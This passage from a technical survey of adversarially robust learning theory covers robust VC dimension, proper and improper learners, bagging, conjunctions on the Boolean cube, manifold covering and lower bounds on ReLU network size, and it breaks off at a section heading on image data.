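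For other classes, either dimension can be much larger than the other. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only the two constant classifiers can be robust. The class of all classifiers has infinite VC dimension, but a single example is then enough to learn the right constant.

In the opposite direction, Cullina and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension 1 and robust VC dimension at least d. The inputs are the points of a d-dimensional grid with whole-number coordinates, and each hypothesis labels a single grid point +1 and all others −1. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1. The construction uses d negative examples, where example i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 in all the others. If a hypothesis's positive point y consists of zeros and ones, the adversary can move example i to y exactly when yᵢ = 0, since yᵢ = 1 would require changing coordinate i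 by 2. The 2^d choices of y therefore give all 2^d patterns of failure. The examples' perturbation sets overlap heavily, so one positive point can lie in many of them.

A class with a large robust VC dimension can still be easy to learn. On this grid, no hypothesis is robust on a positive example, so if some hypothesis has zero robust loss, all the data are negative. A learner can then choose the point it labels positive at random from a million grid points that are at least 3 apart. Each data point is within reach of at most one of them, so the expected robust loss is at most one in a million, even without training data.

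### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that has no such escape. Every hypothesis in it has to fail somewhere, and the learner cannot tell where failure would be harmless. For a sample of m examples, the construction works as follows:

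1. Choose 3m points whose balls of radius r do not overlap.
2. For every set B of m of these points, define a classifier h_B. In the ball around each point of B, pick a new point that no other classifier uses, and let h_B output −1 there. Everywhere else, h_B outputs +1.
3. Choose 2m of the 3m points at random. The data are uniform over these 2m points, and all have the label +1.

An adversary can move any point of B to a point where h_B outputs −1, so h_B is robust only on the other 2m points. Its standard loss is always zero, because the data lie at the centers of the balls and h_B outputs −1 only away from the centers. If B consists of the m points without data, the robust loss of h_B is also zero.

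The class has VC dimension 1 because no two classifiers share a trap. Two traps of the same classifier always get equal labels, and two traps of different classifiers never both get the label −1. The class therefore cannot produce all four labelings of any pair of traps.

A proper learner has to choose some B, and thus m points on which to fail. It will avoid the points it has seen, but there are at most m of those. At least 2m points remain, and each carries data with probability at least 1/2. On average, therefore, at least m/2 of the learner's m failures fall on points that carry data. Since 2m points carry data in all, the expected robust loss is at least 1/4. The loss cannot exceed 1, so it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

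For m = 1,000, a sample typically contains about 787 distinct points. Each of the other 2,213 points carries data with probability 0.55, so even the best proper learner has an expected robust loss of about 27 percent.

To build a single class for which no fixed sample size is always enough, Montasser and colleagues placed infinitely many such blocks side by side, one for each m, and made each block's classifiers output −1 at the centers of all the other blocks. The VC dimension is still 1. For every m there is a distribution on which m examples are not enough, though the distribution changes with m. On the block with m = 1,000, about 20,000 examples would probably include all 2,000 data points, and robust empirical risk minimization would then return the right classifier. On the block with m = 20,000, the same number of examples is still not enough.

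The classifiers in this class are highly artificial. For m = 10, each ball contains about 10 million traps, one for every classifier that fails there. If the adversary has only k possible moves per input, there can be at most k traps per ball, which limits m to order ln k. The number of examples a proper learner needs can therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. The same counting argument, with m bad points among 3m, applies to the hyperplanes with patches on a sphere that Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues used in their work on tolerance.

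### What the learner is missing

On the parallel segments, a learner lacks the positions of a few points next to each gap, and examples from elsewhere cannot replace them. In the class with traps, all data points are equally informative, and the learner finds out from each one only that it should not fail there. The labels are all +1, so they add no information. The learner does not know which unseen points carry data, but this matters only because it has to fail on m points. A learner that may return the constant classifier +1 can achieve zero robust loss without any data.

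An improper learner has no such advantage on a single segment with a gap exactly 2r wide, because possible examples of opposite classes can be perturbed to the same point. This conflict does not arise in the class with traps, because the perturbation sets of the data points are disjoint.

Montasser and colleagues introduced the robust shattering dimension RS_U, which counts conflicts of this kind. The sets on the grid also overlap, but they create no such conflicts because all the examples there have the same label.

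### The first improper learner

An improper learner can also succeed by combining members of the class. In a block of the class with traps, the majority vote of any three different classifiers is +1 everywhere, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any given point.

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension v can be robustly learned by a majority vote of classifiers. Their learner runs robust empirical risk minimization on many small subsets of the sample, each with order v examples. It then uses boosting, which reweights the data after each round, to select classifiers whose majority vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example. The vote can be reconstructed from a small part of the sample, so it cannot do much worse on new data than on the sample.

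The 2019 bound on the number of examples needed is of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of hypotheses for which every assignment of labels to them occurs at some input. It can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, or 2,047 for v = 10, so the bound is exponential in v for some classes. The learner also runs the minimizer about n^v times on a sample of n examples. Whether the number of examples could be linear in v remained open.

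### Bagging robust classifiers

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, answers this question with a much simpler algorithm. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote. The robust version has four steps:

1. Choose a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t examples of the sample.
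3. Run robust empirical risk minimization on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this on the order of v* + ln(1/δ) times and return the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust loss of the vote is at most of order

(v + ln(1/δ))/n.

The bound holds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, and v* affects only the number of repetitions. The paper also proves a 2022 conjecture that a quantity determining which classes are robustly learnable is at most of order v. It is a preprint from August 2026, and Montasser discloses using ChatGPT and Codex to develop several of its ideas and proofs.

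The main step reduces robust loss to standard loss by fixing the adversary's perturbations in advance. Let f_S be the classifier that robust empirical risk minimization returns on a sample S of n examples. Let q(z, y) be the probability, over random samples S, that f_S gives the point z a label other than y.

- Before drawing the sample, fix a map φ that sends every input x to one point of U(x).
- Applying the hypotheses to φ(x) instead of x gives a new class, whose VC dimension is at most v. If the new class can label some inputs in every possible way, the original class can do the same with their images under φ.
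- The classifier f_S is robust on its sample, so it is correct at φ(x) for every training example x. On the moved inputs it is therefore an ordinary classifier without training errors, and ordinary VC theory applies. A recent form of the theory says that the average of q(φ(x), y)² over random examples is at most cv/n, for some constant c.
- Since this holds for every fixed map, it holds for the worst one, which sends each x to the point of U(x) where q is largest. (If there is no largest value, a map that comes close will do.)

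The last step is valid because the worst map depends on the distribution and the algorithm, but not on the sample. A vote over many independent samples can be wrong at a point in U(x) only if q is at least 1/2 there. By the bound on the average of q², the probability that a random example x has such a point in U(x) is at most 4cv/n.

The same argument does not work for a single classifier f_S, because the adversary chooses the worst point after seeing f_S. The map therefore changes with the sample, and the VC bound no longer applies.

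In the class with traps, a vote over independent samples of m examples is wrong at a trap only if more than half of the samples produce the one classifier that has this trap. That classifier is robust on each of these samples, so they must all miss every data point on which it fails. If it fails on two or more of the 2m data points, a sample misses all of them with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^m, which is less than 0.37. A classifier that comes from more than half of the samples can therefore fail on only one data point. At most one classifier can come from more than half of the samples, so the robust loss of the vote is at most 1/(2m). For m = 1,000, this is 0.05 percent, compared with about 27 percent for the best single classifier.

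A real learner has only one sample, so it has to imitate independent samples by resampling. Montasser justifies this by leaving out one example at a time. Take n fixed examples and draw n − 1 of them with replacement. A given example is missing from the draw with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e. If it is present, the resulting classifier is correct on its whole perturbation set, so every failure there comes from a draw without it. The failure rate among draws without the example is therefore at most e times the rate among all draws. The worst-map argument, applied to the uniform distribution over the n examples, then shows that a vote over the draws that leave out an example can fail on that example for only about v of the n examples. As in the proof for the maximum-margin classifier, this count bounds the expected loss on new data. Averaging over the values of t turns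 the bound on expected loss into one that holds with high probability.

Finally, the learner cannot take a vote over all possible resamples, but a random selection of order v* of them is enough. The VC theorem for the dual class guarantees that their vote is close to the full vote on all inputs simultaneously.

### Why the number of calls can be so large

In standard learning, a majority vote of three classifiers, each trained without errors on its own part of the sample, achieves the best possible rate. Robust learning can require many more classifiers. Montasser proved that for every v there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes only v* − 1 calls to the minimizer has robust loss above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has.

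For v = 1, v* is 3, so by the theorem two calls can be too few. Every input in this construction has a correct label, +1 or −1, and at most one classifier in a very large class gets it wrong. For each label and each classifier, there is an input with that correct label that only that classifier gets wrong. Each example's perturbation set contains only inputs with the same correct label as the example. One classifier, the target, makes no errors on any of these sets. Because so many classifiers fit the sample, the minimizer is unlikely to return the target.

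Suppose that it returns two others. There is an input with correct label +1 that only the first one gets wrong, and an input with correct label −1 that only the second one gets wrong:

| Classifier | Input from a positive example | Input from a negative example |
|---|---|---|
| First returned | −1 | −1 |
| Second returned | +1 | +1 |
| All others, including the target | +1 | −1 |

Each returned classifier gives the two inputs the same label, so the learner cannot use the classifiers to tell the inputs apart. The training data do not help either, because the class consists of many blocks with the same structure, the inputs of each block are shuffled separately, and a test example almost always comes from a block with no training examples. Any rule for combining the two classifiers is therefore wrong about half of the time. With a third classifier, the majority vote is correct on every input,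 since at most one of the three can be wrong on any input.

For larger v, up to 2^v − 1 classifiers can be wrong on the same input, so the learner needs 2^(v+1) − 1 different classifiers to guarantee that the correct ones are a majority on every input. With one fewer, the classifiers can be split into two groups of 2^v − 1, and there is a pair of inputs like the one in the table. For v = 10, the theorem shows that 2,046 calls are not enough.

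The perturbation sets in this construction overlap, since many examples with the same label can share an input. But the bound is on the number of calls to the minimizer, not the number of examples, and it applies only to learners that know the class solely through those calls. A learner that knew how the inputs in each block were shuffled could determine every correct label directly.

### What follows for linear classifiers

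In d dimensions, linear classifiers have VC dimension d + 1 and a dual VC dimension of the same order. Bagging therefore reaches a robust loss of order d/n on all linearly r-separable data, in every norm, with a number of calls to robust empirical risk minimization proportional to d. The bound for robust empirical risk minimization alone has an extra factor of ln(n/d).

The d/n lower bound on the parallel segments thus has the right order once n is large enough for it to hold. For an ℓ_∞ adversary, both bounds apply to all learners and differ only by a constant factor. The same is true for a Euclidean adversary if the segments' gap positions vary within a range that shrinks as n grows. For learners that must return a hyperplane, the general upper bound still includes the logarithm, because a majority vote of hyperplanes is usually not a hyperplane.

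Removing the logarithm has little practical value at ordinary sample sizes. For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, ln(n/d) is about 9. Multiplying the constants in the bagging proof gives about 30,000 times the unspecified constant c, so the older bound is probably stronger at this size.

The theorem also implies that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning only on distributions where standard learning is easier than in the worst case. In the worst case over all distributions, standard learning needs on the order of v/ε examples, and robust learning needs at most a constant factor more. The parallel segments are one example of an easier distribution, because their large margin makes accuracy easier to achieve. In the class with traps, every hypothesis is accurate, and only proper learners need the extra examples for robustness.

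### Robustness against most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker goal that requires a classifier to be correct on most perturbations of an example instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats it as a balance between average and worst-case performance. We can count a classifier as failing on an example only if it mislabels more than a fraction κ of the ball around it, measured by volume.

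The original class with traps then becomes trivial, because single points have no volume, so every classifier stays within the allowed fraction of errors. A small change makes proper learning fail again. In each ball, every classifier now outputs −1 on a region that fills exactly a fraction κ of the volume, and each trap becomes its own tiny region outside that one. A classifier then mislabels more than the allowed fraction exactly in the balls where it has a trap. The VC dimension is still 1, because all the classifiers agree on the large region, and the number of failures is unchanged.

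This version depends on an exact threshold. Suppose instead that some hypothesis mislabels at most a fraction κ/2 of the ball around almost every example, while the learner may mislabel up to κ. About v/κ² random points in a ball are enough to estimate the mislabeled fraction for all hypotheses at once, with error below κ/4. A proper learner can choose a hypothesis that mislabels at most about 3κ/4 of these test points around each training example. As in tolerant learning, the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of test points, so the learner needs on the order of v ln(v/κ)/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors.

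On a single segment, tolerating a fraction κ of the perturbations has the same effect as reducing the radius from r to r(1 − 2κ). With r = 1 and κ = 0.05, every threshold within 0.1 of the center of the gap has zero loss, so the 1/n rate disappears, as it does when the gap is slightly wider than 2r.

The change is much larger in high dimension. A random point in a Euclidean ball of radius r is usually about r/√d from the center in any given direction. For d = 100 and κ = 0.05, an example therefore passes if it is at least about 0.16r from the hyperplane, whereas full robustness requires a distance of r. The data on the parallel segments lie at distance r from the true hyperplane, so a learned hyperplane can be misplaced by about 0.8r before any example fails. With a million examples and r = 1, the typical error at each gap is about 0.0001, far below this tolerance, so the loss of order d/n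 vanishes.

The perturbations that cause that loss occupy almost none of the ball's volume. For d = 100, less than one part in 10³⁶ of the volume lies more than 0.9r from the center in the direction of the hyperplane. Random noise will practically never produce such a perturbation, but an adversary who knows the hyperplane can compute one directly.

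## The Boolean cube and curved boundaries

On the parallel segments, a region that the sample misses causes a robust loss about equal to the region's probability. On the Boolean cube, the loss can be far greater, because an adversary can move half of all inputs into a region so rare that a sample of billions would miss it. On curved surfaces, a learner may need examples on every patch of the data. For some data that a hyperplane separates perfectly, no neural network of reasonable size is robust, however many examples it is trained on.

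### A loss that follows the true concept

The Boolean cube is the set of all strings of d bits, and the adversary may flip up to r of them. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, assume that a true concept c assigns a label, 0 or 1, to every string. They measure a classifier h by its exact-in-the-ball loss, or exact loss for short:

P[ there is a z within r bit flips of x with h(z) ≠ c(z) ].

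The robust loss of the earlier sections compares h(z) with c(x), the label of the original input. The exact loss compares h(z) with c(z), the true label of the altered input. If the true concept c is constant within distance r of each data point, the two losses are equal.

Otherwise, either loss can be zero while the other is positive. On the single segment with r = 1, for example, the negative data end at 1 and the positive data begin at 3. If the true concept changes its label at 1.8, it has an exact loss of 0 but a robust loss of 8 percent, because an adversary can push the negative examples between 0.8 and 1 past 1.8. The threshold at the center of the gap, 2, has a robust loss of 0 but an exact loss of 8 percent, because the same examples can reach points between 1.8 and 2, where the two thresholds assign different labels.

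Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact loss because, on the cube, even the true concept often has positive robust loss. A parity concept, which depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, changes its label whenever one of those bits flips. Its own robust loss is therefore 1 if r is at least 1. However, a learner cannot compute the exact loss even on its own sample, since it does not know the labels of the altered inputs.

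This missing knowledge can make learning impossible. Suppose the true concept is either the first bit or the second bit, and the two bits are equal in every input that occurs. Both concepts then give every sample the same labels, and the standard loss is zero whichever bit the learner chooses. But flipping one of the two bits makes the concepts disagree, and at such a point any classifier contradicts one of them. Its exact losses for the two concepts therefore add up to at least 1, so for every learner and every sample size, one of the concepts leads to an expected exact loss of at least 1/2.

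The strip argument for the single segment also used two possibilities that fit the same sample, but in that case a learner could eventually distinguish them with more data. Gourdeau and colleagues extended the two-bit example to almost every concept class. Unless a class consists of at most two concepts that differ everywhere, there is a distribution on the cube for which every learner with a sample size polynomial in d fails, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

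### Conjunctions that the sample never satisfies

The distributions in that theorem are contrived, but an ordinary one can also be hard. Let the inputs be uniform over the cube. A monotone conjunction is a concept that outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in some fixed set are 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be two such conjunctions of length l, with no bit in common, and let the true concept be one of them, chosen by a coin flip. The lower bound takes three steps:

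1. A random input satisfies either conjunction with probability 2^(−l). All n examples fail both conjunctions with probability (1 − 2^(−l))^(2n), which is at least 1/2 as long as n is below about 0.35 · 2^l. In that case every label is 0 and the sample contains no information about which concept is the true one.
2. At least half of all inputs have l/2 or more ones among the bits of c₂. An adversary with r = l/2 can set the remaining ones and satisfy c₂. If the input did not satisfy c₁ before, it still does not, because the conjunctions share no bits. The two concepts therefore disagree within reach of nearly half of all inputs.
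3. Every classifier is wrong about one of the two concepts wherever they disagree. Its expected exact loss is therefore at least about 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 for long conjunctions.

With l = 2r, the argument covers all sample sizes up to about 0.35 · 4^r. This limit is polynomial in d if r is a constant times log d, but if r grows faster than log d, no polynomial number of examples is enough. For d = 1,000 and r = 20, the adversary flips 2 percent of the bits, and a learner with 380 billion examples still has an expected exact loss of about 1/8.

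The standard loss is tiny without any data, because the classifier that always outputs 0 is wrong only with probability 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. Its exact loss depends on how often an adversary can complete the conjunction:

| Bits the adversary may flip | Exact loss of the always-0 classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 0.0000007 |
| 10 | 0.1 percent |
| 15 | 8 percent |
| 20 | 56 percent |

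A random input has about 20 ones among the 40 bits, so a budget of 5 is almost never enough and a budget of 20 usually is. For comparison, Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 2018 result that an adversary with on the order of √d bit flips can raise a classifier's error from 0.01 to 1/2. That result assumes the classifier already makes some error, while the conjunction argument shows that a learner cannot avoid making one.

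The same table shows why learning is possible when the adversary can flip order log d bits. The usual algorithm starts with the conjunction of all d bits and removes bit i whenever it sees a positive example in which that bit is 0. It never removes a bit that belongs to the true conjunction, so it can only err by outputting 0 where the true label is 1. If the true conjunction is short, positive examples are common and the algorithm soon finds it exactly. If it is long, the adversary can hardly ever reach an input with true label 1, so these errors rarely matter. The proof covers all distributions in which the probabilities of neighboring strings differ by at most a constant factor.

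In this construction, the positive examples are the informative ones. Each eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant bits, so 15 of them would leave an average of only 0.03 out of 960. But an input is positive with probability only 2^(−40), even though more than half of all inputs lie within 20 bit flips of a positive one.

The hardness depends on the choice of loss. Under the robust loss of the earlier sections, the always-0 classifier fails only on inputs whose original label is 1, so its loss is one in a trillion for every r. A learner needs exponentially many examples only if its predictions must match the true concept at the perturbed input, rather than the original label.

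The 2021 journal version of the first paper extended the results to monotone decision lists, which test one bit after another and output the label of the first test that succeeds, according to *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022). *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* states the lower bound as exponential in r and applies it to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions. Linear classifiers on the cube are one such class, because a conjunction of l bits outputs 1 exactly when their sum exceeds l − 1/2. As of 2022, it was not known whether linear classifiers can be learned efficiently against order log d flips.

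Robust learning on the cube can also be computationally hard, even when the data are separated. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this under either loss. Their construction starts with a class that no efficient algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense, repeats every input bit 2r + 1 times, and appends the correct label as a last bit. Ordinary learning becomes trivial because the last bit is the label, but an adversary can flip that bit, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. Inputs of opposite classes differ in more than 2r bits, and a majority vote within each group of copies undoes any r flips, so a robust classifier exists. The sample size stays moderate, of order ln|C|/ε for a finite class C.

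### Queries near the examples

If the sample does not show how the true concept behaves near the data, the learner could use local membership queries, which return the true label of a chosen point within some distance of a training example. If the sample contains a positive example, the learner can identify the conjunction with d queries, by flipping each of the example's d bits in turn and checking whether the label changes. In the hard case the sample contains no positive example, and the learner would have to find one.

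Gourdeau and colleagues prove that queries do not help with this for conjunctions that may also require some bits to be 0. The proof uses two disjoint sets of 2r bits each. On each set there are 2^(2r) conjunctions that use all its bits, so there are 2^(4r) pairs. Any point satisfies exactly one conjunction on each set, so a label of 0 rules out at most 2 · 2^(2r) pairs. After 2^r random examples and 2^(r−1) queries, all with label 0, at most a fraction 3/2^r of the pairs has been ruled out. For r ≥ 2, at least a quarter remain, and the expected exact loss is at least 15/256, or about 6 percent. This holds however far from the examples the learner may query. The counting argument fails for monotone conjunctions, because each set of bits then allows only one conjunction. Whether queries help with those is an open question.

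A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a whole classifier and one of its training examples and learns whether the classifier agrees with the true concept everywhere within a given radius of the example. If it does not, the answer includes a point where they disagree. If this radius equals the adversary's, conjunctions become easy to learn under every distribution:

- Start with the conjunction of all 2d literals, that is, every bit and every negated bit. Remove the literals that a positive example contradicts.
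- For each example, submit the current conjunction. A counterexample must be a point with true label 1 that the conjunction labels 0, because the conjunction still contains every literal of the true concept. It therefore eliminates at least one more literal.
- Once an example has passed, later removals cannot make it fail, so n examples require at most n + 2d queries.

The counterexamples are the positive examples missing from the random sample. There are about 3^d conjunctions, and one with error above ε passes n random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 110,000 examples and 112,000 queries are enough. Without queries, the learner needs more than 380 billion random examples when r = 20.

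The query radius must be at least as large as the adversary's. Suppose that all the data are the string of d zeros and that the true concept is the conjunction of either the first r bits or the first r + 1 bits. Both conjunctions output 0 on every point fewer than r flips from the data, so queries within that range cannot distinguish them. They disagree at a point exactly r flips away, so every learner limited to those queries has an expected exact loss of at least 1/2 against an adversary that can flip r bits.

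For linear classifiers with real inputs and a Euclidean adversary, Gourdeau and colleagues prove an upper bound of order d³/ε on the number of examples, ignoring the dependence on the failure probability. The number of queries can be infinite even for thresholds on a line, because each counterexample may lie closer to the true threshold than the last. They avoid this by limiting the adversary's precision, so that it may return a point only if the learner's classifier and the true one disagree throughout a ball of radius τ around it. For thresholds on an interval of length B, the best learner then makes about log₂(B/τ) mistakes.

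In practice, an attack algorithm could serve as the equivalence query, which would make the method a form of adversarial training. Under the exact loss, though, someone has to supply the true label of each attacked point, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the label of the original example.

### Covering separated manifolds

With real-valued inputs and the usual robust loss, the number of examples needed can also be exponential in the dimension of the data, rather than in the adversary's budget. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, place each class on its own manifold, a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space. The adversary may start at any point of the surface, so the classifier has to be correct on the whole tube of radius r around it. This is a stricter goal than a small robust loss, because the classifier must be correct even around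 parts of the surface where data is rare.

Let 2s be the smallest distance between the classes, with s > r. A sample is a δ-cover if every point of the data lies within δ of an example from its own class. How small δ must be depends on the learner:

- For the nearest-neighbor rule, only the closest example matters. A point in the tube of its own class is at most r + δ from an example of that class and at least 2s − r from every example of the other. The rule is therefore correct if δ ≤ 2(s − r), ties aside.
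- A ball-based learner gives each example's label to the whole ball of radius s around it and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Every point in the tube has to lie in one of these balls, so r + δ must be at most s, and δ at most s − r.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training with the ball-based learner. Both conditions become impossible for a finite sample to meet as r approaches s and the gap between the two tubes closes.

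To count the examples, suppose that the data of one class fill a flat k-dimensional cube with side W and that the examples form a regular grid with spacing Δ. The centers of the grid cells are furthest from the examples, at distance √k Δ/2. Setting this equal to δ gives Δ = 2δ/√k, so the grid has about

(√k W / (2δ))^k

points. The dimension k is in the exponent, while d does not appear at all. For W = 20 and δ = 1, the grid has 200 points if k = 2 and 10¹⁵ if k = 10. A cleverer arrangement cannot avoid the exponential growth. Each example covers at most the volume V_k δ^k of a k-dimensional ball, where V_k is the volume of the ball with radius 1, so any cover needs at least W^k/(V_k δ^k) examples. For k = 10, that is still 4 × 10¹². Random examples cover the data less efficiently than a grid, because some cells receive several before others receive one.

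The factor of two between the conditions on δ can therefore become a large factor in the number of examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two parallel flat pieces at distance 2, where s = 1. The shortest way off a flat piece is perpendicular to it, so the distance from a point in the tube to the nearest example is at most √(r² + δ²) instead of r + δ. Nearest neighbor then needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − r), and the ball-based learner needs δ ≤ √(1 − r²). The numbers of examples differ by a factor of

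(2/√(1 + r))^k,

which is at least 2^(k/2). For r = 0.5 and k = 10, the factor is about 135.

These bounds apply to two particular learners, and a maximum-margin linear learner can do far better on the same data. Suppose that 60 examples fall at random on the two flat pieces with k = 10. If we ignore the direction across the gap, no hyperplane separates the two classes' examples, except with probability below one in a million. The maximum-margin hyperplane therefore runs exactly halfway between the two pieces, which makes it robust for every r < 1. Nearest neighbor needs more than 100 billion examples for a guarantee at r = 0.5. The linear learner succeeds because it is restricted to flat boundaries and every example lies at the edge of the gap. If the boundary could be curved, one class's surface could bulge toward the other class between any two examples, and only an example on the bulge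 would show it.

The guarantee for nearest neighbor also fails when labels are noisy. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) contrasts it with a 2018 result for points whose true label is uncertain, which found that a vote among neighbors is robust with at least order √(dn log n) neighbors but not with a small constant number.

### Small balls in a high-dimensional tube

The dimension d returns if the balls around the examples are no larger than the tube itself. The data are k-dimensional, but the tube around them is d-dimensional. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare volumes and find that n balls of radius r fill at most a fraction of order

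(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · r^k n / (volume of the data)

of a tube with the same radius. This goes to zero as d grows. For a square of side 20 and r = 1, about 200 balls cover the square in any dimension, but covering its tube takes at least dW²/(2π) of them, or about 64,000 for d = 1,000.

Training against attacks of radius r guarantees correct labels only on these balls. The volume bound therefore limits what the training guarantees, but a network may still be correct between the balls. In experiments with two such squares at distance 2, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks against attacks of radius 1 on 450 examples. Attacks of smaller radius still succeeded, and they became easier to find as d increased. Training sets of 1,682 and 6,498 examples helped, especially in low dimensions, but did not make the networks fully robust.

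Nearest neighbor was perfect with 450 examples at every radius tested, but the layout of the examples may exaggerate its advantage. The paper describes a single grid for both squares. If each example directly faces one on the other square, the nearest-neighbor boundary lies exactly halfway between the squares at any density, so even one example per square would be enough.

### Robust boundaries need more pieces

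The shape of the boundary also determines how large a classifier has to be. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two concentric circles, one for each class, with radii 1 and 3. A ReLU network divides the plane into regions and is linear on each, so its decision boundary consists of straight segments. A segment that stays between the two tubes covers at most an angle of 2 arccos((1 + r)/(3 − r)) as seen from the center, so the boundary has at least

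π / arccos((1 + r)/(3 − r))

segments. That means 3 for r = 0, 8 for r = 0.9 and 23 for r = 0.99. For concentric spheres in d dimensions with little room between the tubes, the number of flat pieces is exponential in d. With the same radii, r = 0.9 and d = 100, it exceeds 10³³. This does not yet imply a huge network, because the number of linear regions can itself grow exponentially with the number of layers.

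Li, Jin and colleagues, in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), prove a lower bound on the number of parameters. Their data lie in the unit cube, and inputs of opposite classes are at least 2s apart in the ℓ_∞ or Euclidean norm. A hyperplane separates the classes, so ordinary learning needs only a linear classifier and a number of examples proportional to d. Yet for every radius r < s there are such data on which any ReLU network with fewer than order

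(1/(2s))^((d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust loss above a positive constant. For 2s = 0.1 and d = 100, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶ parameters, constants aside.

The construction for the ℓ_∞ norm starts with a grid on the hyperplane x_d = 1/2. The grid has K points along each of the other d − 1 axes, where K is 1/(2s) rounded down, so neighboring points are at least 2s apart. The construction then moves each point a tiny distance t, arbitrarily up or down, and labels it +1 if it went up and −1 if it went down. The hyperplane x_d = 1/2 labels all the data correctly, but an adversary with r > t can move every example across it, so the hyperplane's robust loss is 1. The data are linearly separable and well separated, but not linearly r-separable. A robust boundary has to pass at least r below every +1 point and at least r above every −1 point, so it must bend wherever neighbors have different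 labels.

### Counting the labelings

Each original grid point lies within the adversary's reach of the example that came from it, so a classifier that is robust at that example must give the grid point the example's label. A robust classifier must therefore reproduce the arbitrary pattern of ups and downs on all N = K^(d−1) grid points.

If networks of a given size could do this perfectly for every pattern, they could label the N points in all 2^N ways, so their VC dimension would be at least N. The theorem also allows some mistakes. Suppose that for every pattern some network is right on 90 percent of the grid points. Each network's labeling can match at most about 2^(0.47N) patterns this closely, so the networks together must produce at least 2^(0.53N) different labelings. A class of VC dimension v produces at most (eN/v)^v labelings, so v must be at least about N/10. Li and colleagues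 count labelings of subsets with half the points and obtain a lower bound of 0.05N.

The last step is to bound the VC dimension v in terms of the number of parameters M. Networks with M parameters can have many architectures, but they all fit into one larger network with order M³ parameters. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its parameter count, so v is at most about M⁶, which explains the 6 in the exponent. The same reasoning applies, with a different exponent, to every family of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters.

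The theorem limits what a network of a given size can represent, so it holds even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. The same data also require a large sample, by the classical argument with random labels. If the ups and downs are independent coin flips, the expected robust loss after n examples is at least ½(1 − n/N) for every learner, including one that can return classifiers of unlimited size. Although all the data lie next to the hyperplane, each example gives information only about its own label. This doesn't contradict the upper bounds for linear classifiers, because those bounds compare the learner with the best hyperplane, and no hyperplane is robust here.

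A small network can be robust on data that still takes many examples to learn. On the parallel segments, a classifier with d + 1 parameters is perfectly robust, but the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to come close to it. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that for some distributions, the number of examples needed to generalize exceeds the size of a network that represents the data.

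Fitting a finite training set robustly takes far fewer parameters. Li and colleagues show that order nd parameters, up to logarithms, are enough to classify n separated examples robustly if r is below s/2. For a million examples in 100 dimensions that is about 10⁸ parameters, so a network of this size can have zero robust loss on its training set and a constant robust loss on new data. They conjecture that the gap between robust training and test loss seen in practice comes from such limits on what networks can represent, not from weak training algorithms. The theorem supports this only for data as irregular as the grid, since a different distribution with the same separation could have a simple robust boundary.

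### When the data have few dimensions

If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold with k much smaller than d, a smaller network can be enough. The proof starts from a robust function that exists for any two separated classes A and B:

f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)).

It is positive near A and negative near B, and it changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance. A network only has to approximate it on the manifold. Under a regularity condition on the manifold, Li and colleagues achieve this with about

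(√d/(s − r))^(O(k log d))

parameters. The exponent contains k log d, whereas without a manifold it is d. The saving is therefore large only if k is far below d/log d.

This result uses a weaker definition of robustness, in which the adversary may move an input only to other points on the manifold, so it does not guarantee that the smaller network resists attacks that leave the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied such attacks, and on their concentric circles at least 88 percent of the perturbations they found were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data.

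Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (2s√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters for manifolds and conclude that exponential growth in k is unavoidable. The bound is informative only if 2s√(d/k) is below 1, which for 2s = 0.1 requires d to be less than 100k. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, the formula gives a number below 1, so it does not rule out a small robust network in that case.

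## Image data: separation, sample size and points near the boundary

In common image datasets, the classes lie much further apart than the attacks in robustness experiments can move an image. Even so, the best classifiers for CIFAR-10 still fail on about a quarter of the test images under attack. Larger training sets improve robustness, but slowly. Favoring training images near a classifier's decision boundary helps in some experiments and not in others. The theory is about images at the edge of a class, which may not be the ones near the classifier's boundary.

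### Distances between classes

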